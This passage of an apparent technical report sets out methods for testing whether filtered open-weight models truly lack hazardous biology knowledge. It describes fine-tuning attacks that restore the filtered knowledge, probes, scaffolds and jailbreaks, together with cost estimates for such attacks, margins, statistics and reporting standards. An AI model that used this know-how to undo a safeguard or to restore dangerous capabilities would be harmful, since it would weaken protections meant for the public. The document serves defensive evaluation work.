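| Experiment | Weights | Recovered? | Tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER*, filtering alone | 1.03 billion | Yes, at predicting medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | under 1 cent |
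| *DETER*, with suppression | 1.03 billion | Yes, at predicting medical papers | 2.09 million | 0.01% | about 4 cents |
| Protein-model study | 3 billion | Yes, at filling in viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.4% | $47 to $79 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | No, on biology questions | 305 million | 0.06% | about $42 |

The figures differ partly because 0.10 million is the point at which recovery happened, whereas 305 million is the point at which O'Brien and colleagues stopped. The protein-model study's estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 assumes that the model had fully recovered by the end of the attack. Full recovery might cost more, or it might cost less with a learning rate tuned for speed, such as the one Glarou and Jaggi used.

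The measures of recovery also differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which depends partly on knowing how such papers are written. Their unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so it had no advantage in style or layout. A filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning what a PubMed paper looks like, before it learned much medicine. To answer a question about a virus, however, a model needs to know the particular fact.

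The paper's results suggest that the distinction between predicting medical text and answering medical questions matters. The attack on the two largest models continued well after both the suppressed and the filtered versions had matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text, yet the suppressed version still ended up worse than the filtered one at medical questions. A developer who defines recovery by text prediction may therefore declare a safeguard broken too early, and one who uses text prediction to certify that knowledge is missing may be measuring the model's command of style rather than its knowledge.

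Model size and training determine how much knowledge there is to recover. The *DETER* models saw about 21 billion tokens in pretraining, against 550 billion for the Deep Ignorance models. An unfiltered model with so little training probably has less medical knowledge, which makes it easier to match. The difference between the two attacks falls from about 3,000-fold to about 110-fold when measured as a share of pretraining tokens.

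The effect of the removed subject is harder to judge. Earlier work suggests that removing a broad field lasts longer than removing a niche one, and medicine is broad, which would make the *DETER* figure higher, not lower. But the *DETER* filter deliberately left biology in, and a model that knows biology can learn medicine more easily. The Deep Ignorance keyword filter removed a lot of ordinary biology along with the hazardous kind. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

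Token counts are a poor unit for comparing protein models with language models, because a token in ESM-2 is a single amino acid, while a token in a language model is often a whole word. Recovery in the protein models took more tokens than the entire Deep Ignorance attack but cost a similar amount.

### Whether larger models cost more to restore

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models take more resources to attack. In the protein-model study, recovery took more resources as model size increased, and the attack needed a larger share of pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, had found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute. In *DETER*, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone fell from 0.13 million at 113 million weights to 0.10 million at 1 billion, but when suppression was added to filtering, it rose from 0.39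 million to 2.09 million.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of units. In the filtering-only models from *DETER*, attacking the larger model took about a quarter fewer tokens, but each token took nine times as much compute, so the attack's total compute rose about sevenfold. Pretraining compute rose about 83-fold, because Glarou and Jaggi trained larger models on proportionally more text, as Rathi and Radford did. The attack therefore became more expensive in dollars even though it used less compute relative to pretraining. The protein team trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so its pretraining compute grew much more slowly with model size.

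The protein team's evidence for a rising share is also weaker at the largest sizes. Its 3-billion-weight model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as its 650-million-weight model. Dividing the 14 to 24 exaFLOPs the larger model needed by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which includes the 4.1 to 4.6 the smaller model needed. The two models may therefore have needed the same number of tokens. The team initially guessed that larger models would need fewer because they learn faster from each example, but the larger models also had a larger gap to close.

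None of these trends extends beyond 3 billion parameters. A developer releasing a model twenty times that size should attack that model directly rather than extrapolate the required effort from smaller ones.

### Data or compute as the real barrier

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. An attacker who trains an open dense model with 70 billion weights on 300 million tokens needs 6 × 70 billion × 300 million FLOPs, or 126 exaFLOPs. At 34 percent utilisation, that takes about 104 H100-hours, which cost about $420 at $4 an hour. The model is too big to train on one chip, but an attacker who rented 16 could finish in under seven hours. Trying 30 combinations of learning rates, weight rescalings and random seeds would cost about $12,500.

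Creating the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost more than $200,000, nearly 500 times as much as one attack. O'Brien and colleagues cite this figure to argue that good data may become the key bottleneck. They think collecting such data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert input, and that data on real weapons may be much harder to assemble than harmless proxy data.

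The $200,000 is a poor estimate of an attacker's costs, though, because it includes the cost of the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The Deep Ignorance attack used only the accompanying papers, which other people had already written. In some fields, the material is free and already organised, as protein sequences are. An attacker may also make some progress with permitted data, as the protein experiment showed.

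Data costs also fall sharply after the first attack. If one group assembles a good training set and shares it, the next group gets it for free. If the first group publishes the retrained model, later users don't need the data, compute or skill to retrain the model themselves. If a safety case for an open model relies on the cost of data, it should therefore explain why nobody able to pay that cost would share the result.

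Data is a stronger barrier if the important knowledge is secret, if nobody has written it down, or if only an expert can tell good sources from bad ones. The attacker could also run out of it. If restoring the 70-billion-weight model took 100 times as many tokens, the compute would cost about $42,000, which a small company could afford. But the attacker would need 30 billion tokens, and the papers in the Deep Ignorance attack contained only about 150 million, which the team used twice. More repetition might help, but at some point the attacker would be limited by the supply of new text rather than by money.

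At this model size, compute is hardly a barrier to anyone who can fine-tune a model. Whether data is a barrier depends on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort put into a fine-tuning dataset and how well it works is not well understood. An evaluator could measure this relationship on a harmless proxy subject. One team would collect training data without access to the developer's withheld documents, and another would use those documents. If the two attacks did equally well, the first team's spending would be a realistic estimate of the data cost. If the first team's attack did much worse, the developer would have evidence that data is an obstacle.

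### When to stop

The simplest rule is to match the resources of the adversary named in the claim, so that the evaluation tests exactly what the developer claimed. If the claim concerns three people with $20,000 and two years, the evaluator gives the same resources to a team at least as capable, or adds enough money and staff to make up for having less time. OpenAI has assumed a much better-funded attacker, with a seven-figure budget.

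Matching the budget to the adversary's resources fails if the description of the adversary is wrong or goes out of date. Computing gets cheaper, and a coding agent may supply skill that the adversary was supposed to lack. The evaluator may also spend as much as the adversary would without having the same skill. With open weights, the person who misuses a model need not be the person who retrained it. A hobbyist or a university group might restore the missing knowledge for harmless reasons and publish the result. The budget should therefore match that of the best-resourced people who might plausibly do this, even if the concern is misuse by a novice.

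A second rule, which avoids guessing about adversaries, is that the evaluator continues until further effort stops improving the result. That point is hard to recognise. In one of the protein-model study's fine-tuning runs, the model scored only 0.244 on non-viral proteins at the first check, while two otherwise identical runs scored about 0.51. By the next check, the first run had reached 0.523. An evaluator with only that run might have stopped at the first check, concluding that the training was damaging the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) warns of a related problem, that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as the training continues.

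A result can also level off under one kind of attack while another does better. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on viral sequences for 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 H100-hours, or about $116 at $4 an hour. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viruses rose steadily from 0.034 to 0.164.

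Wei and colleagues then tried a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity, on a sample of laboratory measurements. The probe reached 0.159 without any fine-tuning of the model, and fine-tuning the model first barely improved that score. An evaluator who used only fine-tuning would have estimated that this result required 29 H100-hours, when the probe needed almost no compute, and one who stopped after a few steps would have missed the result. However, the same kind of probe reached about 0.10 when fitted to a Llama model that had never trained on DNA sequences, so much of the score came from the measurements used to fit the probe rather than from Evo 2.

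Progress may also stop because the evaluator is using the wrong data. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on close relatives of the test virus, it took 50 steps (0.72 H100-hours) for the model to predict that virus's DNA as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its pretraining. In one of two experiments with more distant relatives, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. That result reflects the limits of the training set and is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a better one.

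Even a real plateau in performance may be irrelevant. If performance keeps rising until the evaluator has spent $10 million, that doesn't contradict a claim that people with $20,000 can't elicit the capability.

The third rule is to continue elicitation until the attack costs more than the adversary's next-best route. If someone can get the same help from another open model for $500, they have no reason to spend $50,000 retraining the filtered one. For example, Black and colleagues used four H100s to fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They then tested whether it could predict which mutations help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, although that virus was not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.59. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8, so anyone who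 wanted these predictions would do better to use it.

The experiment is weak evidence about how well the filter works. On 12 viral genomes that the model had not seen, fine-tuning lowered its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next letter, from 3.83 to 3.55. Random guessing among DNA's four letters gives 4. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. On the 110 genomes used for training, perplexity fell to 2.16, so the model had probably memorised much of them. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance. They also had no unfiltered version of the model for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the filter's effect they had reversed.

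Comparing routes on a single task can mislead too. EVEscape does one job, while a retrained general model might help with many jobs that have no specialised tool, as Black and colleagues note.

The protein models show a deeper problem with this rule. Restoring the largest filtered model costs up to $79, but the original ESM-2, whose developers didn't filter out viruses, is free to download. The evaluator could therefore stop before running a single attack. That would be sensible when assessing the extra risk of releasing the filtered model, but it wouldn't establish an inability claim. Alternatives also change, and the filtered model may be more capable in other ways, so the restored version could be better than any existing substitute. And if every developer can point to the others' models, none of them has a reason to make its own safer.

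For an inability claim, the adversary's means should set the minimum budget, because only that rule tests the claim as stated. In the 70-billion-weight example, an adversary with $20,000 and a suitable dataset could afford about 48 full attacks, so an evaluator who ran three would have tested a much weaker claim. The evaluator should also check whether the best result is still rising when the budget is spent. If it is, the evaluator should keep going, because the claim could be false if the adversary's budget was even modestly underestimated. The next-best route is more useful for deciding whether to release a model whose inability claim has already failed.

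## Setting the margin and reading a null result

An evaluator who has spent the whole budget without breaking the claim still has to decide whether the best score is low enough. The danger level is the score at which the inability claim would fail, and the margin is how far below it the best elicited score has to be. The margin allows for three things:

- sampling error, because the model may have been unlucky with the questions or the runs
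- missed elicitation, because the evaluator may not have found the best attacks that already exist
- later progress, because people will invent better methods after the test

The claim passes only if the best score plus all three allowances is still below the danger level.

### Estimating the allowances

Because of sampling error, a model that answers 42 percent of 400 questions correctly might have scored 39 or 45 percent on another 400 of the same kind. The standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95 percent upper limit about 4 points above the score. With 100 questions, the limit would be about 8 points above it.

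That formula accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Results can also vary a lot between identical runs, according to an example testing protocol from METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Under the protocol, if the confidence interval still includes the danger level, evaluators must either rerun every task or treat the model as above that level. They must also correct for stopping early, because each extra look at the results is another chance of a lucky pass. If an evaluator looks twice, with a 5 percent chance of a false pass each time, the overall chance can be as high as 10 percent. Allowing only 2.5 percent at each look keeps the overall chance to at most 5 percent.

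Picking the highest score from many attacks creates the opposite error, an overestimate, because that score is probably a little too high by chance. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best attack on one set of questions and measuring its score on another.

The evaluator can estimate missed elicitation from the gains in successive rounds of attack. Suppose three rounds add 7, 3 and 1 points. If each later round added at most half as much as the one before, all the remaining rounds together would add at most 1 point. Positive controls give a second estimate. An attack set that recovers 32 of 34 deliberately hidden points has missed 2. METR also suggests asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score.

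Goemans and colleagues propose setting the danger level conservatively to allow for capabilities that elicitation missed. This has the same effect as a larger margin, but the developer should state how many points it has allowed for this. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the allowance is large enough, or whether the developer has counted it twice.

Later progress is the hardest part to estimate, and estimates usually start from past progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it tools or having it choose among many candidate answers. They converted each improvement into the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase, and some to more than a 20-fold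 increase. Any fine-tuning the techniques needed typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues based these estimates on other teams' published results and had little confidence in any single one.

A developer can convert these multiples into points by testing its own models of different sizes. If scores rise by 6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a 5-fold gain is worth about 4 points and a 20-fold gain about 8. The developer of a filtered model should measure this slope on unfiltered models. The slope for filtered models may be too shallow, because more training on filtered data adds little of the missing subject, while new methods might supply that knowledge and produce a larger gain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, for example, predictions about viral mutations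 improved with scale only 36 percent as much in filtered models as in unfiltered ones.

In a separate study, METR (2024) measured progress directly by testing versions of GPT-4 on 195 agentic tasks. OpenAI's own post-training raised the success rate by 26 points, from about 5 to 30 percent. METR's better prompts, tools and selection among candidate actions raised it by another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The scores before and after METR's changes each had a margin of error of 6 points. If the errors were independent, the true gain from those changes could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points, so an evaluator who read "not significant" as "no gain" would have made no allowance for a gain that may have been real.

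More recent gains have been larger in some settings. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. A scaffold is software that organises a model's steps and tools. The scaffolds raised the smaller model's score by an average of 27.5 points on a 100-point scale, without changing its weights. The baseline had no scaffold, so an evaluator who has already built a good one should expect a smaller gain. Still, the result suggests that a model can improve after release because other models have improved.

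Some jumps would exceed any reasonable margin. New software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory flaws from 5 to 71 percent, a gain that would have exceeded any margin smaller than 66 points. Developers can use past gains to justify a margin for ordinary progress, but not to answer Barnett and Thiergart's objection that tests set no absolute upper limit. They should at least show how they chose the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised one company's "safety buffer" for lacking that detail.

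### A worked margin

Suppose an inability claim fails at a score of 60 on a 400-question test. The model scores 31 by default, and three rounds of prompting and fine-tuning raise its score to 38, 41 and 42. To the best score, the evaluator adds 5 points for error (4 for sampling and 1 for missed elicitation) and 10 for later progress. The total is 57, so the claim passes. The evaluator then gives the model relevant documents, and its best score rises to 47.

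| | Prompting and fine-tuning | With documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Best elicited score | 42 | 47 |
| Sampling error | 4 | 4 |
| Missed elicitation | 1 | 1 |
| Later progress | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 57 | 62 |
| Result against a danger level of 60 | Passes | Fails |

The failure means that the developer hasn't established the claim, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the model has still never scored 60. The evaluator had also relied too much on the shrinking gains, allowing 1 point for missed elicitation when one untried class of attack was worth 5.

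Asking four times as many questions would halve the sampling error to about 2 points, but the total would still be about 60. The developer could instead add a safeguard that stops the model from using dangerous documents, then repeat the test. The developer could also narrow the claim to what the model knows without documents, but the claim would then no longer cover an adversary who has them.

Missed elicitation and later progress both push the true figure up, so it is safer to add the three allowances, for a total of 15 points, unless the developer has already assumed an extreme value for each. A developer might object that all three are unlikely to be needed in full at once, and instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, as engineers often do with independent random errors. That would give about 11 points, and the model would pass even with documents, but the method suits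 errors that are equally likely to go either way.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Some evaluations compare two groups, such as people with the model and people with only a search engine. If the groups perform similarly, the developer may report "no significant difference" and conclude that the model doesn't help.

A significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data are surprising enough to reject that assumption. If they aren't, there may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that this kind of test can only provide evidence against the assumption of no effect, never for it.

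Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A study with 36 percent power will miss the effect nearly two times out of three. The largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology had 36 percent power (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model a virology workflow. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off.

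Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 percent) without, and the difference was not significant. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, and with so few successes the trial had only 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. They may well have helped somewhat, since the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

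An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable effect in advance, assumes that the real effect is at least that large, and checks whether the data rule this out. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual version, which runs one test against an upper limit and one against a lower limit. The protein-model researchers used it to show that filtering had barely affected performance on non-viral proteins. An inability claim needs only the upper limit, because it is not a safety problem if the model makes the adversary less capable.

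If the developer in the biology trial had claimed that the models less than double a novice's success rate, the claim would have failed because the data don't rule out a doubling, but a claim that they less than triple it would have passed. The developer must therefore choose the limit before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could pick whichever limit the data support.

Equivalence tests also remove an incentive to run small studies. Under an ordinary significance test, a developer hoping to find no difference does better with 40 questions than with 400. Suppose instead that an equivalence test sets the danger level at 60 percent, and a model answers half the questions correctly. With 40 questions, the upper limit on its true score is about 64 percent, so the inability claim fails. With 400, the limit is about 54 percent and the claim passes, at least before any allowance for missed elicitation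 or later progress.

### What zero successes can show

Some attacks either succeed or fail, and the evaluator may never see a success. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 failures, the bound is 9.5 percent per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, 10 percent. Medical researchers call this shortcut the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use when no one in a drug trial has had a particular side effect.

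If each attempt has a 9.5 percent chance of success, an adversary who can make 20 attempts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.095)²⁰, or 86 percent, of succeeding at least once. The true chance may be far lower, even zero, but 30 failures can't rule out 86 percent at the usual level of confidence.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
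| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 5% |

To keep the adversary's overall chance of success below 5 percent, the evaluator needs about 58 attempts with no successes for every attempt the adversary can make. That is about 1,170 attempts if the adversary has 20, and about 11,700 if the adversary has 200. If the acceptable chance is 1 percent, the ratio rises to about 298 to one.

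Whether a bound is good enough depends on a limit chosen beforehand. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an automated evaluation system, reports no false admissions among 20 components. The upper bound on the false admission rate was 13.9 percent, which met the study's tolerance of 20 percent but would have failed a tolerance of 10 percent.

Comparing two models takes many more prompts than setting a bound for one. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 prompts with no harmful answer are enough to bound a model's rate of harmful answers below 1 percent. Detecting a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent between two models, with 80 percent power, takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

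### Why real attempts don't fit the formula

Thirty rewordings of one prompt may all fail for the same reason, and a thousand questions put to one badly fine-tuned copy of a model test only a single training run. As an approximate correction, Kaur uses the standard method of dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each related group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. If the 1,170 attempts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 344 independent ones. Even this weak correlation raises the adversary's possible success rate over 20 attempts from 5 to about 16 percent.

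Skilled attackers also change each attempt in response to the last. Kaur therefore counts an expert's entire campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against models that have the capability, and wrongly appears to succeed 10 percent of the time against models that lack it. If it fails, the odds that the capability is present fall ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence for a harm rate of 0.05 percent over one of 0.1 percent. The campaign success rates here are invented, and evaluators need positive controls to measure real ones.

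A deeper problem is that a search for attacks isn't a random sample of what adversaries will do. Suppose there are 1,000 possible methods, one of which always works while the rest never do. An evaluator who tries 30 at random has a 97 percent chance of missing the one that works. The formula correctly limits the share of working methods to 9.5 percent, but once somebody publishes the one that works, every adversary can use it. Zero successes in repeated trials of a known attack can limit how often that attack works, but they don't show whether the evaluator tried the right attacks. That depends on the breadth of the attack set and the skill of the people choosing it.

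### Setting the danger level on a proxy benchmark

All these calculations need a danger level, which a proxy benchmark doesn't define. One option, used in the template by Goemans and colleagues, is to base it on how well people do without the model. If novices with a search engine score 40 and trained technicians score 60, the danger level is 60 for a claim that the model can't raise novices to the technicians' level. These baselines are uncertain too, because paid volunteers may try less hard than a real adversary.

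Where such experiments are too expensive, Goemans and colleagues would also accept expert estimates, but the biology trial gives reason for caution about them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6 and 5.2 percent did. Yet unaided novices did much better at growing cells than the researchers had expected. If credible estimates of the danger level range from 50 to 70, a cautious evaluator should use 50, and the model that passed with a total of 57 would fail.

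A developer can also compare the filtered model with models whose effect on people has already been measured. The mid-2025 models did very well on biology benchmarks, sometimes better than experts, but did not clearly raise novices' success. The developer might therefore argue that a filtered model with much lower scores is unlikely to help novices more. This is reasonable supporting evidence, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since users and tools are improving. The trial also can't show how much a model would help an expert.

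Both models need equally good elicitation, as they do when the comparison is with an unfiltered twin. Published scores can't guarantee this because, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes, they combine the model's ability with the effect of its scaffold.

The unfiltered twin's score is a poor choice of danger level unless separate evidence shows what the twin can do. A filtered model that matches a harmless twin is also harmless, but if the twin is far above the danger level, the filtered model could score 20 points lower and still be dangerous.

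### The margin for an open release

The developer of a closed model needs to allow only for progress before the next test, provided that it can respond to a bad result. Davidson and colleagues also accept a smaller buffer where a developer monitors how people use the model and can block risky enhancements. But the next test has to happen on time. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), developers mostly reassess models after new training, so rewriting a scaffold between tests can add capabilities without triggering another assessment.

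Nobody can recall an open model, so the allowance has to cover the whole period of the claim. Suppose new methods add 10 points a year. A closed model that the developer retests every six months needs an allowance of 5 points, while an open model with a two-year claim needs 20. In the worked example, with 5 points for error, the closed model would pass even with documents (47 + 5 + 5 = 57), while the open model would fail even without them (42 + 5 + 20 = 67). Redwood Research describes two ways to deal with improving methods, forecasting them and retesting as they appear, but only forecasting is much use after an open release.

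The developer should also consider that attackers might restore everything the filter removed, in which case the filtered model would perform roughly like its unfiltered twin after the same fine-tuning. If the twin's best score plus the allowances is below the danger level, the claim doesn't depend on the filter. If the twin is above the danger level, the filtered model's low score may last only until somebody fine-tunes it with more resources. The developer then needs a margin for the attacker's resources as well as for the score.

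For example, if the price of computing halves every year, an adversary with $20,000 will be able to buy in two years what costs $80,000 today. The evaluator should therefore spend at least $80,000 on computing now. One full attack on a 70-billion-parameter model costs about $420, so even this larger budget is easy to meet, and the quality of the training data will matter more than the spending.

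## Reporting a negative result

A report of a negative result has to describe everything the testers tried, because the result depends on it. If a developer publishes only "42 percent, below our danger level of 60", readers can't tell whether the testers spent an afternoon writing prompts or six weeks fine-tuning, or whether the developer chose the danger level before seeing the score.

### A reporting checklist

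| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The adversary, the task, the level of help, the adversary's access to the weights, and the end date |
| Model version | The version tested, how it differs from the released one, and which safeguards were on |
| Filter and its known errors | What it removed and at which stage of training, its precision and recall, how the developer measured them, and what replaced the removed text |
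| Comparison model | The unfiltered twin's size, training and scores under the same attacks, or the reason there is no twin |
| Each attack | The data, compute, staff hours, settings tried and number of runs, with the best score as well as the average |
| Positive controls | How the testers hid the capability and how much of it the attacks recovered |
| Attempts and intervals | The number of independent attempts and the uncertainty around each score |
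| Margin | The danger level, where it came from, and the size of each allowance |
| Attacks left untried | Each class of attack the testers skipped, and why |
| What would reopen the question | A score, an event or a date |

Untried attacks are easy to leave out of a report because they produce no results. But a reader who sees no mention of the rescaling attack, for example, may assume that the testers tried it and it failed.

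The condition for reopening the question is most useful as a number. In the earlier example, a best score of 42 plus 15 points of allowances came to 57, against a danger level of 60. Suppose 10 of those 15 points cover a year of later progress. If somebody found an attack that scored 45 the day after the tests, the total would reach 60 and the claim would fail, even though 45 is well below 60. Six months later, if progress is steady, only 5 points of the progress allowance would still be needed, so a score of 50 would be enough to reopen the question.

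### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. It draws on feedback from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and non-profits. It does not cover red teaming or trials with human participants. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the complete version. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it earns a full point on every criterion.

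Three of the criteria concern elicitation. The developer must identify the version tested and, if the released model is different, estimate how the two compare in capability. It must list the active safeguards and say whether, and how hard, testers tried to get around them. It must also describe the prompts, tools, scaffolding, sampling methods and any fine-tuning. Full marks require details of the fine-tuning data and the limits on time and tokens.

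Test conditions can affect whether an inability claim passes. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3 percent under standard conditions. It averages 63.7 percent when the testers add scaffolding, raise the resource limits and keep the best of five answers. If the danger threshold is 60 percent, a developer that published only the standard result would report a pass for a model that failed under the stronger test.

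Other criteria require the developer to say which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether it chose them beforehand. It must also describe what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements. If it plans to release the weights, it must predict how much better elicitation might improve performance over the next 12 to 24 months.

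In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three of the more detailed company reports from spring 2025. They found that none fully described elicitation or stated concretely which results would have changed the conclusion. They also showed why a report should explain the test format. Two successive OpenAI models scored 59 percent on a virology test that asked for one answer per question. On a later, harder version that asked for every correct answer, the newer model scored 44 percent and the older one 35 percent.

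STREAM's criteria omit some evidence that is essential for a filtered model: the filter's error rates, the scores of a matching unfiltered model, and the results of positive controls. A developer could therefore earn full marks without helping readers tell whether a negative result came from a good filter or a weak attack. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a poor evaluation can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully.

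### Registering the plan in advance

Evaluators can pre-register a test by filing a time-stamped plan before they collect data. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. Evaluators define their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then register all of this publicly or privately. After collecting and analysing the data, they file a final report that explains any departures from the plan.

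Registering the test plan makes it harder for an evaluator to stop testing once the result looks reassuring. In the worked example, the model passed after prompting and fine-tuning but failed once the testers added documents. An evaluator who stopped after fine-tuning could have reported a pass without saying anything false. If the registered plan included a test with documents, the evaluator would have to explain why that test was missing.

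It also discourages evaluators from choosing the test after the fact. The strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model scored from 24 to about 40 percent, depending on the version of WMDP-Bio. There are good reasons to prefer the stricter versions, but a developer that chose a version after seeing the scores could pick the one that suited its claim.

Red teaming is harder to plan, because attackers improvise. Carro and colleagues answer that registration still allows exploration and shows which parts of the work the evaluators planned. For an inability claim, the plan can at least specify the danger level, the margin, the classes of attack, the smallest acceptable budget and the rule for stopping. Evaluators need little justification for adding attacks later, since this can only make the claim harder to establish, but they need a good reason to drop an attack, discard questions or raise the danger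 level.

Carro and colleagues say their full protocol does not suit very short timelines, which testers often face before a release. A one-page plan with only those minimum commitments would still prevent the worst abuses.

A dishonest developer could run the tests first and register the plan afterwards. Outside feedback on the plan makes this riskier, since a reviewer may require a method change that the finished tests don't include. The developer could also test several versions of the model and report only the best-looking result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for documenting evaluations, therefore includes questions about earlier versions and unreported results.

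If the plan is too sensitive to publish, the template suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text. A reviewer who later receives the plan can recompute the code, which will almost certainly differ if anyone has changed a word. The hash proves only that the plan existed when the hash was published. A developer could publish hashes of ten plans, each with a different danger level, and later reveal only the most convenient one, so an outside body should keep a list of every plan registered for the model.

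### Results before and after mitigations

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report two sets of results. Pre-mitigation tests use a version of the model that refuses nothing, to estimate what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. Post-mitigation tests check whether the safeguards work.

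They showed the difference by testing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, on chemistry questions from WMDP and on 39 more dangerous requests based on them. Both models answered 70 to 75 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. The models would have looked equally risky if only their knowledge had been tested, and testing only refusals would have hidden how much a successful jailbreak of o1 could reveal.

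One objection is that a safety case needs only one sound argument, so a developer that has proved inability doesn't need to test refusals. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests show whether the safeguards will be good enough for later, more capable models. That is a good reason to run the tests, but an inability argument can be complete without them, because the essential result for an inability claim is the pre-mitigation one.

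With data filtering, there is no pre-mitigation version of the same model, because the filter acts before training starts. A developer can produce a version without refusal training, but its knowledge will still reflect the filtered data. Calling that version "pre-mitigation" could mislead readers into thinking that its score shows what the model would do without any safeguards. The closest equivalent is the unfiltered twin, which is a separate model. The report should therefore name the safeguards in each version, as in this table of invented scores:

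| Version | Default score | Best elicited score |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, with refusal training | 31% | 42% |
| Filtered, without refusal training | 35% | 42% |
| Unfiltered twin, without refusal training | 58% | 66% |

Refusal training lowers the default score by 4 points but makes no difference once the testers attack the model. The filter still makes a difference of 24 points after the attacks. If the developer had published only the first two rows, readers could not have estimated the filter's effect.

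Removing refusals can damage a model, so the version without them isn't always the most capable one. McCaslin and colleagues cite two chemical and biological tests on which a version of o1 with safeguards scored higher than one without. The inability claim should rest on the highest score from any version of the filtered model.

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that building an unrestricted version creates a security risk. A developer that uses a cheaper substitute for a full-size twin should say so and explain how far the results apply to the released model.

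### How strongly to word the result

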